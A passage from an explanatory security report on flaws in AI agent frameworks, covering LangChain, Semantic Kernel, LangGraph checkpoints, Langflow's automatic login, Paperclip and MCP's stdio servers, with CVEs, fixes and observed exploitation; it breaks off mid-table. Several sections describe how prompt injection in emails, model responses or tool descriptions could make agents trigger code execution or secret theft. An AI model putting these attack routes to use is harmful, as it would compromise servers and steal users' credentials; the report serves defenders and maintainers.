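| `allow_dangerous_requests` | Tools that send web requests chosen by the model, and chains that run generated queries on graph databases | LangChain raises an error and does not create the tool or chain |
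| `allow_dangerous_deserialization` | Loading some saved data, such as search indexes, in a format that can run code | LangChain raises an error and does not load the data |

These flags reversed the earlier default, so a developer who copied an old example of a data-frame agent now got an error instead of a working interpreter. However, the error message includes the name of the flag, so a hurried developer can simply set it to remove the error.

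The option names are not always clear either. Mori, a security engineer, describes `allow_dangerous_requests` as an option that lets users run Python in an application for math, but the accompanying code uses it with a toolkit for web requests. A developer adding the flag may also misunderstand what it allows.

Maintainers can argue that these components are meant to run code. On this view, LangChain's data-frame agents are no more vulnerable than Python itself, and the mistake is putting one on a public website without a sandbox.

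Attempts to patch these flaws suggest that security and function do conflict. Ma and colleagues asked AI repair agents to fix flaws that depend on a model's output. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal behavior, but not both. In several of the 20 combinations of agent and model, none of the patches for generated database queries worked. Human maintainers may do better, but they face the same conflict when they restrict an interpreter that users expect to be flexible.

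The argument is weaker when the developer has no reason to expect an interpreter. Someone who creates an agent to run Python on a table knows roughly what it will do, but someone who uses LLMMathChain wants a calculator, and someone who uses Vanna wants to query a database. The maintainers of both tools chose to run general-purpose Python for a job that didn't need it.

### Interpreters behind ordinary tools

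More recent flaws are often of this less obvious kind, where the model only fills in a tool's arguments. Langroid, another framework from the LLMSmith study, has a document-search agent that takes a structured search plan from the model. One field of the plan can contain a calculation, which Langroid passed to pandas to evaluate, so a malicious expression could run commands on the server (CVE-2025-46725). LLMSmith had already found a similar problem in Langroid's agent for tables.

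In May, Microsoft (2026) described two critical flaws its researchers had found in its own framework, Semantic Kernel. The first, CVE-2026-26030, was in the Python version's in-memory vector store, which holds records so that an agent can search them by meaning. The researchers built a hotel finder to demonstrate the flaw. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search function with "Paris" as the city. Semantic Kernel pasted that word into a line of Python and ran the line with `eval` to filter the hotels.

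This is the same mistake as pasting a surname into a SQL query. Comparing a city name with a list of hotels does not require an interpreter. Agents were vulnerable if they used the store with the search plugin's default filter and an outsider could get text into the prompt. The developer did not have to turn on anything labeled dangerous, and would see only a parameter for a city when looking at the search function.

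Semantic Kernel's maintainers had recognized the risk, so their code rejected filters containing any of a list of dangerous names and ran the rest without Python's built-in functions. The researchers got past both measures, much as others had got past PALChain's list in 2023. Version 1.39.4 instead permits only certain kinds of expressions and function calls, and blocks a list of attributes as an extra layer. For people who cannot upgrade, MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) suggests avoiding the in-memory store in production.

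The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, undermined a sandbox. A Semantic Kernel plugin runs the model's Python in an isolated environment on Microsoft's cloud, a kind of protection that LangChain's early chains lacked. The plugin also has helper functions that copy files between the sandbox and the computer running the agent. In the .NET version, the maintainers had accidentally marked the download function as a tool the model could call, and nothing restricted where on the computer the model could save a file. Microsoft showed that an outsider could use this to place a program where Windows would run it the next time someone signed in.

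According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), the flaw affects only developers who use this plugin. They had chosen to run code in isolation, but the maintainers' mistake exposed them anyway. Version 1.71.0 fixed the flaw by removing the download function from the model's list of tools. Microsoft attributes both flaws to the design of the agent and its tools, since the model was turning a request into a function call, as it normally does.

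Microsoft also added a check on file locations for developers who call the download function from their own code. A related flaw in both the Python and .NET versions had let the model upload any file on the computer, including those holding passwords and access keys, into the sandbox. Microsoft says developers must opt in to the new path protection for uploads.

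## Saved agent state that is turned back into live objects

Semantic Kernel ran the model's text as soon as the model had filled in a search. Untrusted input can also take effect much later, after a framework has saved it and loaded it again. For example, the framework saves the supplier's email while the wholesaler's agent waits for the manager, then loads it when the agent resumes. If the stored data determines which objects the framework builds, an outsider who influenced the data may be able to steal secrets or run code.

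### Why agents save state and how loading works

Many frameworks save the conversation and, after each step, a checkpoint, which is a copy of the task's current state. Checkpoints let an agent wait for approval, recover from a crash or return to an earlier point. Some frameworks also store model responses so they can reuse an answer instead of paying for it again.

While a program is running, a message is an object in memory, with data such as the sender and the text, and functions that work on that data. Files and databases store only text or bytes, so the framework has to convert the object before saving it. This conversion is called serialization, and the reverse is called deserialization. JSON, a common text format, can represent text, numbers, lists and dictionaries (sets of named values), but it doesn't record that a dictionary used to be a LangChain message. The framework therefore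 adds a label naming the object's type, or class. When it loads the data, it reads the label, finds the class and creates a new object from the saved values.

Creating an object can run code, because some classes open a file or contact a server during setup. A loader that builds any class named in the data is therefore a sink, since whoever writes the data chooses which code runs. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, gives the writer of the data this much control, which is why LangChain put some loading functions behind the `allow_dangerous_deserialization` flag in 2024. A loader that accepts only classes on an approved list is much safer, but every class on the list has to be harmless whatever values the data supplies.

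### The marker that LangChain did not escape

LangChain's core library converts objects for storage with `dumps` and `dumpd`, and restores them with `load` and `loads`. It marks each saved object with a reserved key in the object's dictionary. The flaw CVE-2025-68664 arose because ordinary data could contain the same key.

For example, if a supplier put the reserved key in an order record's dictionary of extra details, LangChain copied the dictionary unchanged when it saved the record. When it loaded the record, it found the key and treated the supplier's dictionary as one of its own objects.

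An apostrophe in a surname causes the same problem in SQL, and escaping solves both. To escape the data, the saving function can wrap any ordinary dictionary that contains the reserved key, so that the loader returns it as plain data. LangChain left out this step. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher Yarden Porat reported the flaw, says it went unnoticed for two and a half years. Porat himself took a while to find it because he was checking the loading functions, and the missing step belonged in the saving functions.

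Developers who avoided loading untrusted files could still be vulnerable, because the dangerous data came from their own application. LangChain's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), lists 12 ways to reach the flaw. In some, a developer calls the loading functions directly on untrusted data. Others are ordinary features, such as message history, caches of model responses and the first version of event streaming, which reports an agent's progress as it works. That version saved and loaded data internally, so a developer could use it without calling the saving or loading functions. The second version did not have the flaw.

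According to the advisory, the most common route was through the model's response. In LangChain, a response contains the model's text and additional fields, including metadata. A prompt injection in the supplier's email could place a dictionary with the reserved key in one of those fields. Event streaming would then save and reload the response, and the loader would build the object. This could happen even if the agent had no tool for running code and the outsider had no access to the application's data store.

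By default, LangChain's loader also filled in secrets from environment variables, which are named settings that the operating system passes to a program. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in these variables. When the loader found a placeholder for a secret, it looked up the variable named in the placeholder and filled in the value. Unless the developer had turned this off, an outsider who supplied the dictionary could name a variable and get its contents.

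LangChain published the fix in December 2025, in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of the core library. It added the missing escaping and changed three defaults in the loader:

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data containing the reserved key | Saved unchanged, then loaded as an object | Escaped when saved, then loaded as data |
| Secrets in environment variables | Loader reads them | Loader does not read them unless the developer allows it |
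| Classes the loader can build | Any serializable class in a set of trusted packages | Approved classes from the core library, plus any the developer lists |
| Templates in Jinja2, which can run Python | Allowed | Blocked unless the developer removes the check |

The maintainers described the three new loader defaults as breaking changes but said most users' code would work unchanged. For those users, the old defaults had added risk without much convenience. LangChain acknowledged Porat's report within a day and published the fix in less than three weeks. It awarded him $4,000, while its largest previous bounty was $125.

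### Secret theft or code execution

Sources differ on how much damage the flaw could do. The title of the official record, in OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), mentions only extracting secrets. The full advisory adds that an attacker could create objects from the trusted packages, and that some of these objects use the network or open files when they are created.

Cyata found that one approved class in LangChain's package for Amazon's cloud services sent a web request as soon as the loader created it. The saved data controlled where the request went, so an outsider could use it to receive a secret without seeing the agent's reply. This makes the flaw more serious for an agent like the wholesaler's, which reads mail from strangers but is allowed to answer only the company's staff.

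Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* goes further and describes the impact as arbitrary code execution, but does not explain how it would happen. Red Hat's severity score does not fit that description well. It rates the effect on confidentiality as high, on data integrity as low, and on system availability as none. Someone who can run any code on a server can usually change or delete data as well as read it.

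Cyata had looked for a way to run code and found only an indirect one. The approved classes included a prompt template that could use Jinja2. Loading the template did not run anything, but Python code inside it could run if the application later filled it in. Cyata suspected a direct route existed but had not confirmed one. Six months later, in *From SQLi to RCE*, Porat (2026) cited this research and wrote that the JSON loading Cyata had examined does not lead to code execution.

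Porat's colleague Shahar Tal, who co-founded Cyata and now works at the security company Check Point, made a stronger claim in Claroty's podcast interview *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*. He said that what appears to be the same flaw allowed remote code execution and affected any LangChain agent that saved and reloaded its memory. The advisory's list is narrower, and the interview lacks the technical detail to settle the difference. The written accounts support the theft of secrets under the old defaults, but support code execution only in applications that then filled in a template from the outsider's data.

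### The JavaScript version and the prompt-file loader

LangChain's JavaScript version had a nearly identical flaw, CVE-2025-68665. Its saving method also failed to escape the reserved key, according to GCVE's *GHSA-R399-636X-V7F6* (2025). The setting for reading secrets from the environment had no explicit default, but in practice it was on. The fix, in versions 1.1.8 and 0.3.80 of the JavaScript core package, turned this setting off and made the loader raise an error when a secret was missing. It also limited how deeply saved data could be nested, because extreme nesting could crash the loader.

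The maintainers did not add a new list of approved classes to the JavaScript loader, which could already build only the classes in a map of LangChain's standard types and any the developer had added. The same omission occurred in both languages, so it probably came from the shared design of the format rather than one programmer's slip.

Another flaw in the Python core library, CVE-2026-34070, involved saved prompts. LangChain can load a prompt from a configuration, which may name separate files containing the template or examples. The loading functions opened those files without checking that they were in the expected folder. If an application accepted prompt configurations from outsiders, they could read other files on the server, but only those with certain extensions, such as `.txt` or `.json`. The flaw did not let them run code. LangChain fixed it in version 1.2.22 of the core library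 in March 2026.

### LangGraph's fallback format

LangGraph, made by the same company as LangChain, is a framework for multi-step agents that need to keep their state. It saves that state with a component called a checkpointer, which can use one of several databases, including SQLite, which keeps everything in a single file and suits small deployments, and PostgreSQL, which runs as a separate server.

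LangGraph's maintainers knew that some formats were dangerous, and they left pickle off by default. LangGraph normally used msgpack, which stores much the same kinds of data as JSON in a more compact form. But msgpack could not store text containing certain invalid Unicode characters, and when it failed, LangGraph switched to a JSON mode that could run code when the data was loaded. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists versions of the SQLite checkpointer through 2.1.2 as vulnerable in *CVE-2025-64439* (November 7, 2025). Version 3.0.0 fixed the flaw.

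The fallback was part of LangGraph's default behavior, even if most applications rarely used it. A developer who looked at the saved checkpoints would normally have seen msgpack and had little reason to investigate the JSON loader. An agent that reads outside email may also receive text with invalid characters.

### A search of old checkpoints

Twelve days later, on November 19, Porat reported three more flaws to LangChain. Two of them together allowed remote code execution. The first of these, CVE-2025-67644, was a SQL injection in the SQLite checkpointer's search function. An application can search an agent's past checkpoints by fields such as the user's name or the step number. LangGraph sent the field's value separately from the query text, but it pasted the field's name, which a placeholder cannot protect, into the query.

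The second flaw, CVE-2026-28277, was in the code that loaded msgpack data. Msgpack lets a framework add its own types, and LangGraph used this to save Python objects. For some of these objects, the saved data contained the name of a Python function, and the loader called that function with a value from the same data. LangGraph did not check the name against an approved list. The maintainers had disabled pickle, but their addition to msgpack meant that saved data could still cause Python functions to run, much as pickle can. LangChain's core loader was stricter even before its fix, since it accepted only classes from trusted packages.

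An outsider could use the SQL injection to make the search return a fake checkpoint that was never in the database. LangGraph would then load it like any other checkpoint and run the function it named. The attack used only ordinary application input, so the attacker did not have to manipulate a model.

*The Runtime Is the Bug* (morphic, 2026) reports that the advisory for the loading flaw treats it as a post-exploitation issue, meaning that an outsider must already have some way to introduce hostile saved state. That is reasonable for the loading flaw alone, because someone who can write to an application's database has usually done serious damage already. But the SQL injection let an outsider supply a checkpoint without writing to the database, so protecting the stored data would not have been enough.

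The third flaw, CVE-2026-27022, was a similar injection in the checkpointer for Redis, another database. The four LangGraph flaws had different conditions and fixes:

| CVE | Flaw | What an outsider needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64439 | The fallback JSON format could run code on loading | A way to get hostile data saved in that format | Checkpointer 3.0.0, listed November 7, 2025 |
| CVE-2025-67644 | The SQLite search pasted field names into the query | Control of the search filter | `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1, December 10, 2025 |
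| CVE-2026-27022 | The Redis search pasted field names into the query | Control of the search filter | `langgraph-checkpoint-redis` 1.0.2, February 20, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | The msgpack loader called functions named in the data | A way to supply a false checkpoint | `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1, March 5, 2026 |

Porat also gives version 1.0.10 of the main `langgraph` package as the fix for the msgpack flaw, so developers may need to check both packages. The SQLite fix came three weeks after his report and broke the attack he had demonstrated. The loader fix took another three months. During that time, someone who found a different way to supply a false checkpoint could still have run code.

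Attackers could exploit the two search flaws only if the application used the SQLite or Redis checkpointer and let users control the filter passed to `get_state_history`. If the wholesaler's agent only reloaded its own latest checkpoint, an outsider could not use this route. LangChain's hosted service runs on PostgreSQL and was not vulnerable. Check Point notes that self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in login, so developers have to add one to keep strangers away from the functions they expose.

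A developer who exposed the search had little reason to think it could run code. Filtering old checkpoints by user seems only to read records, and the dangerous parts were in LangGraph's query builder and loader. Besides old checkpoints, a successful attack would have exposed the keys for the model, past conversations, customer records and any internal systems the server could reach, according to Check Point.

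Porat found weaker versions of the same mistake elsewhere in LangGraph. The SQLite and PostgreSQL checkpointers inserted some numbers, including the maximum number of results, directly into queries. The code labeled these inputs as integers, but Python does not enforce such labels at runtime, so text could get through. LangChain changed these queries to use parameters. Other researchers independently found both the SQLite injection and the msgpack flaw in late 2025, which suggests that neither was especially hard to find once people looked.

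### Check Point's year-long audit

The LangChain and LangGraph flaws were found in a larger audit. Porat and Tal began the audit at Cyata and continued it at Check Point, which acquired Cyata in 2026. They presented the results on August 5, 2026, at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents, lists the talk as "No tools required: Post-injection exploitation across AI agent frameworks".

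In the podcast interview, Tal says the researchers spent about a year examining LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, Microsoft's Agent Framework, Google's Agent Development Kit and Cloudflare's code mode, which lets agents act by writing code. The interview's summary also names AutoGen, an earlier Microsoft framework. The researchers looked for flaws in the frameworks themselves, which would not depend on a developer adding a vulnerable tool.

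The 21 reported findings led to 12 CVEs. Morphic, citing The Register, counts 11 disclosed vulnerabilities in six frameworks, but that count apparently includes flaws in the Google and Microsoft frameworks that had no CVE, so the two figures cover different sets of flaws. Cloudflare confirmed two critical findings but chose not to publish an advisory, so its flaws had no CVEs either.

Microsoft's Agent Framework could also be attacked through saved state. According to morphic, one user's prompt injection could put malicious data into a checkpoint. When a different user rewound the session to an earlier point, loading the checkpoint could run code on the server. Microsoft strengthened the framework, and Tal says it overhauled how the framework serialized data. Microsoft also paid a $10,000 bounty, but did not issue a CVE because the software was not yet generally available.

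Google's flaw was in a component meant for development, which could write files to the computer, including Python code that would run if the application later imported it. According to morphic, The Register reported that Google initially disputed the finding, then changed the software and paid $3,133.70.

Tal says nearly every framework the researchers examined had a very significant flaw, and that most of the flaws belonged to familiar classes. Insecure deserialization came up repeatedly. Most of the flaws were simple to fix, often by adding a missing check. The audit is not a measure of how common such flaws are across all agent frameworks, because the researchers chose their targets and a longer search would probably have found more. Check Point sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits from attention to the problem. But maintainers' patches and CVEs confirm that many of the flaws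 were real, and several were in widely used software.

The finding in CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, involved a vulnerable PDF parser that, according to Tal, had been around since 2005. The maintainers had called a function to get the text from a document. Tal thinks they did not realize that the parser would also process the document's images, fonts, compressed data and embedded actions.

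A PDF parser resembles a deserializer because it builds complicated structures in memory from a file that a stranger may have written. If the supplier attached an invoice to the email, an agent with this parser would process the whole file before any of its text reached the model. Better resistance to prompt injection would not help, because an attack on the parser could succeed without the model following any instructions. Tal did not give a CVE number for this flaw in the interview or say exactly what an outsider could do with it.

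## Agent builders that start without a login

For most of Langflow's history, anyone who could reach a server running it with default settings could get administrator access without a password, and administrators can run Python on the server. Attacks on Langflow could therefore be much simpler than attacks on LangGraph's checkpoints, for which an outsider needed an application with a particular database and an exposed search function.

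### What a visual builder stores and runs

Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing manager builds the inbox agent herself in Langflow by linking boxes for the mailbox, the model and the order database into a diagram called a flow.

The flow needs the mailbox password, the database password and the model's API key. Langflow can store these credentials in its own database so that other flows can reuse them. It encrypts them, but according to Obsidian Security's *CVE-2025-34291*, an attacker who controls the server can easily decrypt them. A single break-in can therefore give an attacker access to every service the wholesaler has connected.

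If none of the boxes does what the manager needs, she can write a new one in Python, called a custom component, and the server will run it. Unlike LangChain's math chain, custom components need a full Python interpreter, so Langflow's maintainers can't remove it without removing one of the product's main features. Security therefore depends heavily on the login, which restricts who can use the interpreter. Without a login, an outsider can run code the same way the manager does, without a prompt injection or any bug in the part of Langflow that runs the code.

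### The automatic-login default

Langflow had a setting called `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN`, on by default, that let people in without a password. *Sign up and Sign in*, a 2024 page in Langflow's documentation, explains that the setting preserved the behavior of versions before 0.5. When someone opened the editor, the server issued a token that signed them in as the superuser, the account with full administrative rights, without checking who they were. A stranger who found the server's address would have shared this account with its intended users.

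The no-login default made sense on a laptop that only one person can reach, where a password adds a step without keeping anyone out. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes the maintainers' warning in the code that the setting "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments."

Automatic login stayed on when someone moved Langflow to a public server, unless they turned it off. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told the news site The Stack that teams had set up Langflow and similar builders, such as Flowise and n8n, to try out ideas. He said the tools were put on public addresses because someone needed to demonstrate a flow, and then nobody took responsibility for patching them.

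Putting Langflow online is not an obvious misuse, either. In *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use, note that Langflow has a shareable page where visitors can try a flow without installing anything. In June 2026, The Stack reported that Censys, which scans the internet, had counted about 7,000 exposed Langflow servers. Some of these may have had a login, so the count does not show how many were open to attack.

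### The code check that ran code

Langflow checks the Python in a custom component before using it. The check defined each function in the submitted code, on the assumption that defining a function does not run it. In Python, some parts of a definition run immediately, so submitters could use the check to run their own code. Before version 1.3.0, the check accepted submissions from anyone who could reach the server, whether or not automatic login was on.

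According to Obsidian Security, a GitHub user reported the flaw publicly on July 27, 2023. Another user proposed a fix in November 2024, but it was not adopted because it would have broken existing features. The security company Horizon3.ai reported a second way to exploit the check in February 2025. On March 3, 2025, 19 months after the first public report, the maintainers fixed the flaw, now known as CVE-2025-3248, by making the check require a login.

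The 2025 fix made the check require a token, but on servers with default settings, automatic login gave a token to anyone who asked. IBM, which now owns Langflow's main maintainer and publishes its security bulletins, disclosed this combination as CVE-2026-9198 in July 2026. According to IBM's bulletin, it allowed remote code execution on default installations of every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. Developers who installed the fix but kept the default settings therefore remained exposed to almost the same attack for another 16 months.

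The maintainers had tightened access in the meantime. Version 1.5, released later in 2025, added a requirement that other programs include an API key, a long password for software, in their requests to Langflow. At first, a second setting that skipped this requirement was also on by default. Langflow's documentation still listed automatic login as the default for the visual editor in version 1.10. The API key requirement did little to stop an outsider who could get a superuser token the same way the editor did.

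### An attack through the user's browser

A server that outsiders cannot reach directly may still be vulnerable because its users' browsers can reach it. Obsidian Security reported such a flaw, CVE-2025-34291, on July 29, 2025.

Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another site's responses. Langflow's default settings relaxed this protection for every website, and the browser would send one of Langflow's login cookies with requests from other sites. If a user visited a malicious page while signed in, the page could obtain a new token in the user's name and use it to run code on the server. The attack could work even if Langflow ran on a private company network and the user had signed in with a password.

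Langflow 1.6.0, released in September 2025, let developers restrict which websites could send requests, but kept the vulnerable default. Obsidian Security suspects the maintainers hesitated to change it because stricter settings might break deployments that host the editor and the server separately. When Obsidian published its findings on December 5, the latest version was still exploitable by default. The maintainers planned safer defaults for version 1.7, and CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) says a fix came out that month. The alert, which Singapore's cybersecurity agency issued on May 29, 2026, warned that attackers were using the flaw.

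### Public flows, uploads and year-long tokens

Some Langflow functions are meant to work without a login. One of them lets visitors run a flow that its owner has made public. It should have run only the flow the owner had saved, but Rapid7 (2026) explains that it also accepted a flow supplied by the visitor, including any code in it. A password on the editor would not have fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-33017, because the function was deliberately open.

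BeyondMachines, a security news site, says researchers saw attacks within 20 hours of the flaw's disclosure in March 2026. Version 1.9.0 contained the fix, and CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates that release to April 14. Developers who relied on the standard releases would have had to protect their servers some other way for almost four weeks.

Version 1.9.0 also fixed CVE-2026-5027, a flaw in file uploads. Langflow did not check the names of uploaded files, so an attacker could choose a name that placed the file elsewhere on the server, which could lead to code execution. The security company Tenable reported the flaw in January. The Stack says the maintainers took six months to respond and fix it, but judging by the release date of 1.9.0, it was closer to three.

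Langflow's automatic login received its own CVE, CVE-2026-9103, on July 2, 2026. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) describes it as a flaw that gave a superuser token, valid for 365 days, to anyone who could reach the server. Because of Langflow's permissive browser settings, a malicious website might also have stolen a token through a visitor's browser. IBM rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 and listed version 1.10.1 as the fix.

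That release did not turn automatic login off. According to *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026), the earlier fixes shortened the life of the tokens but still let anonymous visitors get a superuser session. In an October bulletin, IBM disclosed another critical authentication flaw, CVE-2026-93680, and a flaw that allowed remote code execution through Langflow's MCP functions. It described one of the flaws in the bulletin as an incomplete fix for automatic login. A module in Metasploit, a public collection of attack tools, already used CVE-2026-93680 to list a server's tools without credentials, though it did not run code.

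The table gives the main flaws in order of their identifiers, with the date on which VulnCheck listed each one as exploited:

| CVE | What an outsider could do | Fix | Listed as exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Run Python through the code check without a login | 1.3.0 | April 12, 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Take over a user's session through a malicious web page | December 2025 update | January 23, 2026 |
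| CVE-2026-33017 | Run code through the function for public flows | 1.9.0 | March 19, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-5027 | Write files elsewhere on the server through an upload | 1.9.0 | June 8, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9103 | Get a superuser token from automatic login | 1.10.1 | Not listed separately |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Use such a token to run Python through the code check | 1.10.1 | August 4, 2026 |

### A password that survived automatic login

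Developers who turned automatic login off could still be exposed. By default, Langflow created a superuser account with the same username and password on every installation. It was supposed to remove this account when the developer turned automatic login off.

Horizon3.ai found that the removal often failed. According to its notice, *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability*, versions up to 1.10.1 kept the account if it had a recorded login time, and automatic login recorded one during normal use. If the wholesaler had tried Langflow with the default settings and secured it later, the server could have kept accepting a publicly known administrator password.

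An IBM bulletin of July 14, 2026 describes a very similar problem, CVE-2026-13446, in the same versions. According to the bulletin, Langflow applied the fixed credentials at startup even if the operator had chosen others. Operators who had found the right setting and changed it were still exposed, so lack of skill was not the cause. Version 1.10.2 corrected the flaw.

### What Langflow does now

Langflow 1.13.0, released on October 22, 2026, turned automatic login off by default, which its release notes list as a breaking change. The current version of Langflow's *API keys and authentication* says that the server will not start until someone sets a superuser password. Version 1.12.8, released the same day as 1.13.0, still had automatic login on.

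Upgrading leaves some existing servers insecure. If an old configuration file turns automatic login on, that setting overrides the new default. Turning automatic login off does not cancel sessions or API keys that the server has issued, so an outsider who got one earlier may still be able to use it. The new default also applies only to official packages, tagged source archives and Docker images (ready-made copies for running in containers). The maintainers make the change in a separate step for each release, so a copy built from the development code may still sign everyone in.

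The switch also inconvenienced legitimate users. Under automatic login, a user's flows could belong to an account with a generated password that the user had never seen. Anyone who upgraded without first setting a new password could lose access to their work until they followed a recovery procedure. PHP and Rails users had faced similar disruption when maintainers reversed convenient defaults.

Other defaults are still permissive:

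- Users can write custom components, and flows can use Langflow's built-in code interpreters. Langflow has an optional sandbox, but it covers only two of the tools that run Python.
- Any website can send requests to the server with a user's credentials, although the cookie that made Obsidian Security's attack possible now has a stricter setting.
- Anyone who can reach the server can register an account, but the account stays inactive until a superuser approves it.

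Langflow's documentation recommends changing several of these settings on a server whose users do not all trust one another. The login keeps strangers out, but under the default settings a colleague who can build flows can still run code on the server and may be able to reach other users' credentials.

### Attacks on decoys and on real servers

Before 2026, VulnCheck knew of only one Langflow flaw that attackers had exploited, CVE-2025-3248. By late August 2026, Reiter and colleagues had counted 11 more. A week later, SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* reported attacks on another, CVE-2026-0768. CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities listed only six Langflow flaws at the end of October.

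Much of VulnCheck's evidence comes from decoys it calls canaries, which are real, vulnerable copies of Langflow that the company puts online to watch what attackers do. It recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts against them using three of the flaws. The attacks were real, but the figure doesn't measure the number of victims, because the decoys belonged to VulnCheck and a single attacker can make thousands of automated attempts.

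Reiter and colleagues followed two attackers in detail. Eight days after VulnCheck set up a decoy running version 1.6.9 with automatic login on, the first attacker broke into it. The attacker used CVE-2026-5027 to install remote-access software and a program that collected credentials and sent them to an outside server. On May 30, that program finished in about 20 seconds.

The second attacker got in through CVE-2025-3248 in April 2026, more than a year after the fix. The attacker used the machine to mine cryptocurrency, disabled its audit log and then began scanning for other targets. As Reiter and colleagues describe the attacks, neither involved manipulating a language model. The builder was useful to the attackers as a computer with stored keys and access to other systems.

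Other monitoring data also show more evidence of attackers' interest than of damage. SecurityWeek reported over 360 attempts to exploit CVE-2026-0768 on VulnCheck's decoys in the UK. The attackers were looking for secret keys, environment variables and remote access to the machine. In the last two weeks of August, CrowdSec saw attempts from 275 internet addresses to exploit CVE-2026-33497, which can expose the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens.

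Attackers have compromised Langflow servers. Obsidian Security cites research by the security company Trend Micro, which found them using CVE-2025-3248 to install Flodric, malware that adds a machine to a botnet (a network of computers under an attacker's control). Trent says that ransomware groups used the same flaw. The sources give much less detail about attacks using CVE-2026-9198. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-9198 (GCVE-0-2026-9198)* (2026) reproduces CISA's entry, which confirms exploitation and says that the flaw affects "default Langflow deployments". But Field Effect's *Langflow vulnerability chain under active exploitation* (2026) notes that neither CISA nor IBM had identified the attackers or described their campaigns.

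VulnCheck also found hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers still online. Censys's figure of 7,000 is much higher, but it is a count of exposed servers, not vulnerable ones. Neither figure is an estimate of how many servers attackers had broken into.

### Paperclip's local and password-protected modes

Paperclip, an open-source platform for running groups of agents, had a similar problem in its local mode. *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three flaws that the company Oasis Security found in the platform. Local mode accepted connections only from the same computer, the restriction that MongoDB adopted to keep databases off the internet, but it treated every request as coming from an administrator.

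This arrangement does not account for the developer's web browser, which runs on the same computer and loads pages written by strangers. Oasis Security showed that a malicious page could use DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat a local program as part of the page's own website. The page could then act as Paperclip's administrator and run commands on the developer's machine. Version 0.3.1 fixed this by checking the hostname, the site name the browser includes in each request.

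Paperclip also had a mode that required a login, but anyone could create an account without confirming an email address. A new user could then approve their own request for a powerful access key and use it to import an agent configured to run a command on the server. This flaw, CVE-2026-41679, received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Version 2026.416.0 fixed it by allowing only administrators to import a new group of agents.

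## How the Model Context Protocol starts tools and checks who is calling

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had problems similar to both of Paperclip's, trusting local requests and running commands that outsiders supply, and many more applications inherited them. Its official code starts a local tool by running whatever command it receives. For at least a year, the code also did not check by default which website had sent a request to a local tool. Developers download this code more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

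### Hosts, clients and servers

In the Model Context Protocol (2025), a host application runs one or more clients, each connected to a server. The host is the program a person uses, such as a coding assistant or the wholesaler's purchasing agent. A server offers tools or data and may be a small program on the same laptop rather than a separate machine. The wholesaler's agent might have one client for a mail server and another for a server that looks up orders.

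After connecting, the client requests a list of the server's tools. The host adds their names and descriptions to the model's prompt, so a malicious server could put instructions for the model in those descriptions. When the model outputs a tool call, the client sends it to the server and returns the result.

The Model Context Protocol has two standard transports, or ways for a client and server to exchange messages. With stdio, the client starts the server as a program on the same computer. They communicate through standard input and output, the text channels an operating system gives every program. Other computers can't contact the server because it opens no network port. But it normally runs with the user's own permissions, so it can read any file the user can.

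With Streamable HTTP, the server runs separately and accepts web requests at an address, often from many clients. That address may be on the public internet or only on the user's computer. Anyone who can reach it can send a request, so the server needs a way to decide which requests to answer.

The specification marks requirements with MUST, recommendations with SHOULD and free choices with OPTIONAL. Most developers use an official software development kit rather than implement these rules themselves. The MCP project publishes these libraries for Python, TypeScript and other languages. A kit's default behavior therefore matters more to most applications than the wording of the specification.

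| | Local program (stdio) | Network server (HTTP) |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the server | The client | Whoever operates the server |
| Authorization | Should not use MCP's system, and takes any credentials from the program's environment | Optional, but should follow MCP's system if used |
| Checking which website sent a request | Does not apply | Required |
| Accepting only local connections when run locally | Does not apply | Recommended |
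| What the official kits did by default | Ran the command they received | Left out the website check until fixes that began in late 2025 |

### A configuration that names a command

To start a stdio server, the client needs the name of a program and its arguments, which usually come from a configuration file. The kit passes them to the operating system. The TypeScript code that Cantina reproduces runs the program without a shell. This prevents an ordinary shell injection, in which someone hides a second command inside an argument, but it doesn't help if an outsider can choose the program.

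Nobody outside the wholesaler can do that if a developer writes the command into a file and leaves it there. But if an application lets its users add MCP servers through a web page, anyone who can submit the form can run a program on the application's server.

The security company OX Security found this in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, during work that began in November 2025. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, users could add a stdio server to GPT Researcher by supplying a command. If the command did not start a working MCP server, the user got an error, but only after the command had run. The researchers first suspected LangChain's MCP adapter, then traced the behavior to the official MCP kit that the adapter is built on.

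OX Security contacted Anthropic on January 7, 2026, and published its findings on April 15. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 12 CVEs in downstream products and flaws without CVE numbers in five products. The first announcement listed ten products with CVEs but mistakenly gave Jaaz Bisheng's CVE number. The table uses the CVE numbers from the advisory and adds patch information from the announcement and from VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*.

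| Product | CVE | What an outsider needed | Reported fix |
|---|---|---|---|
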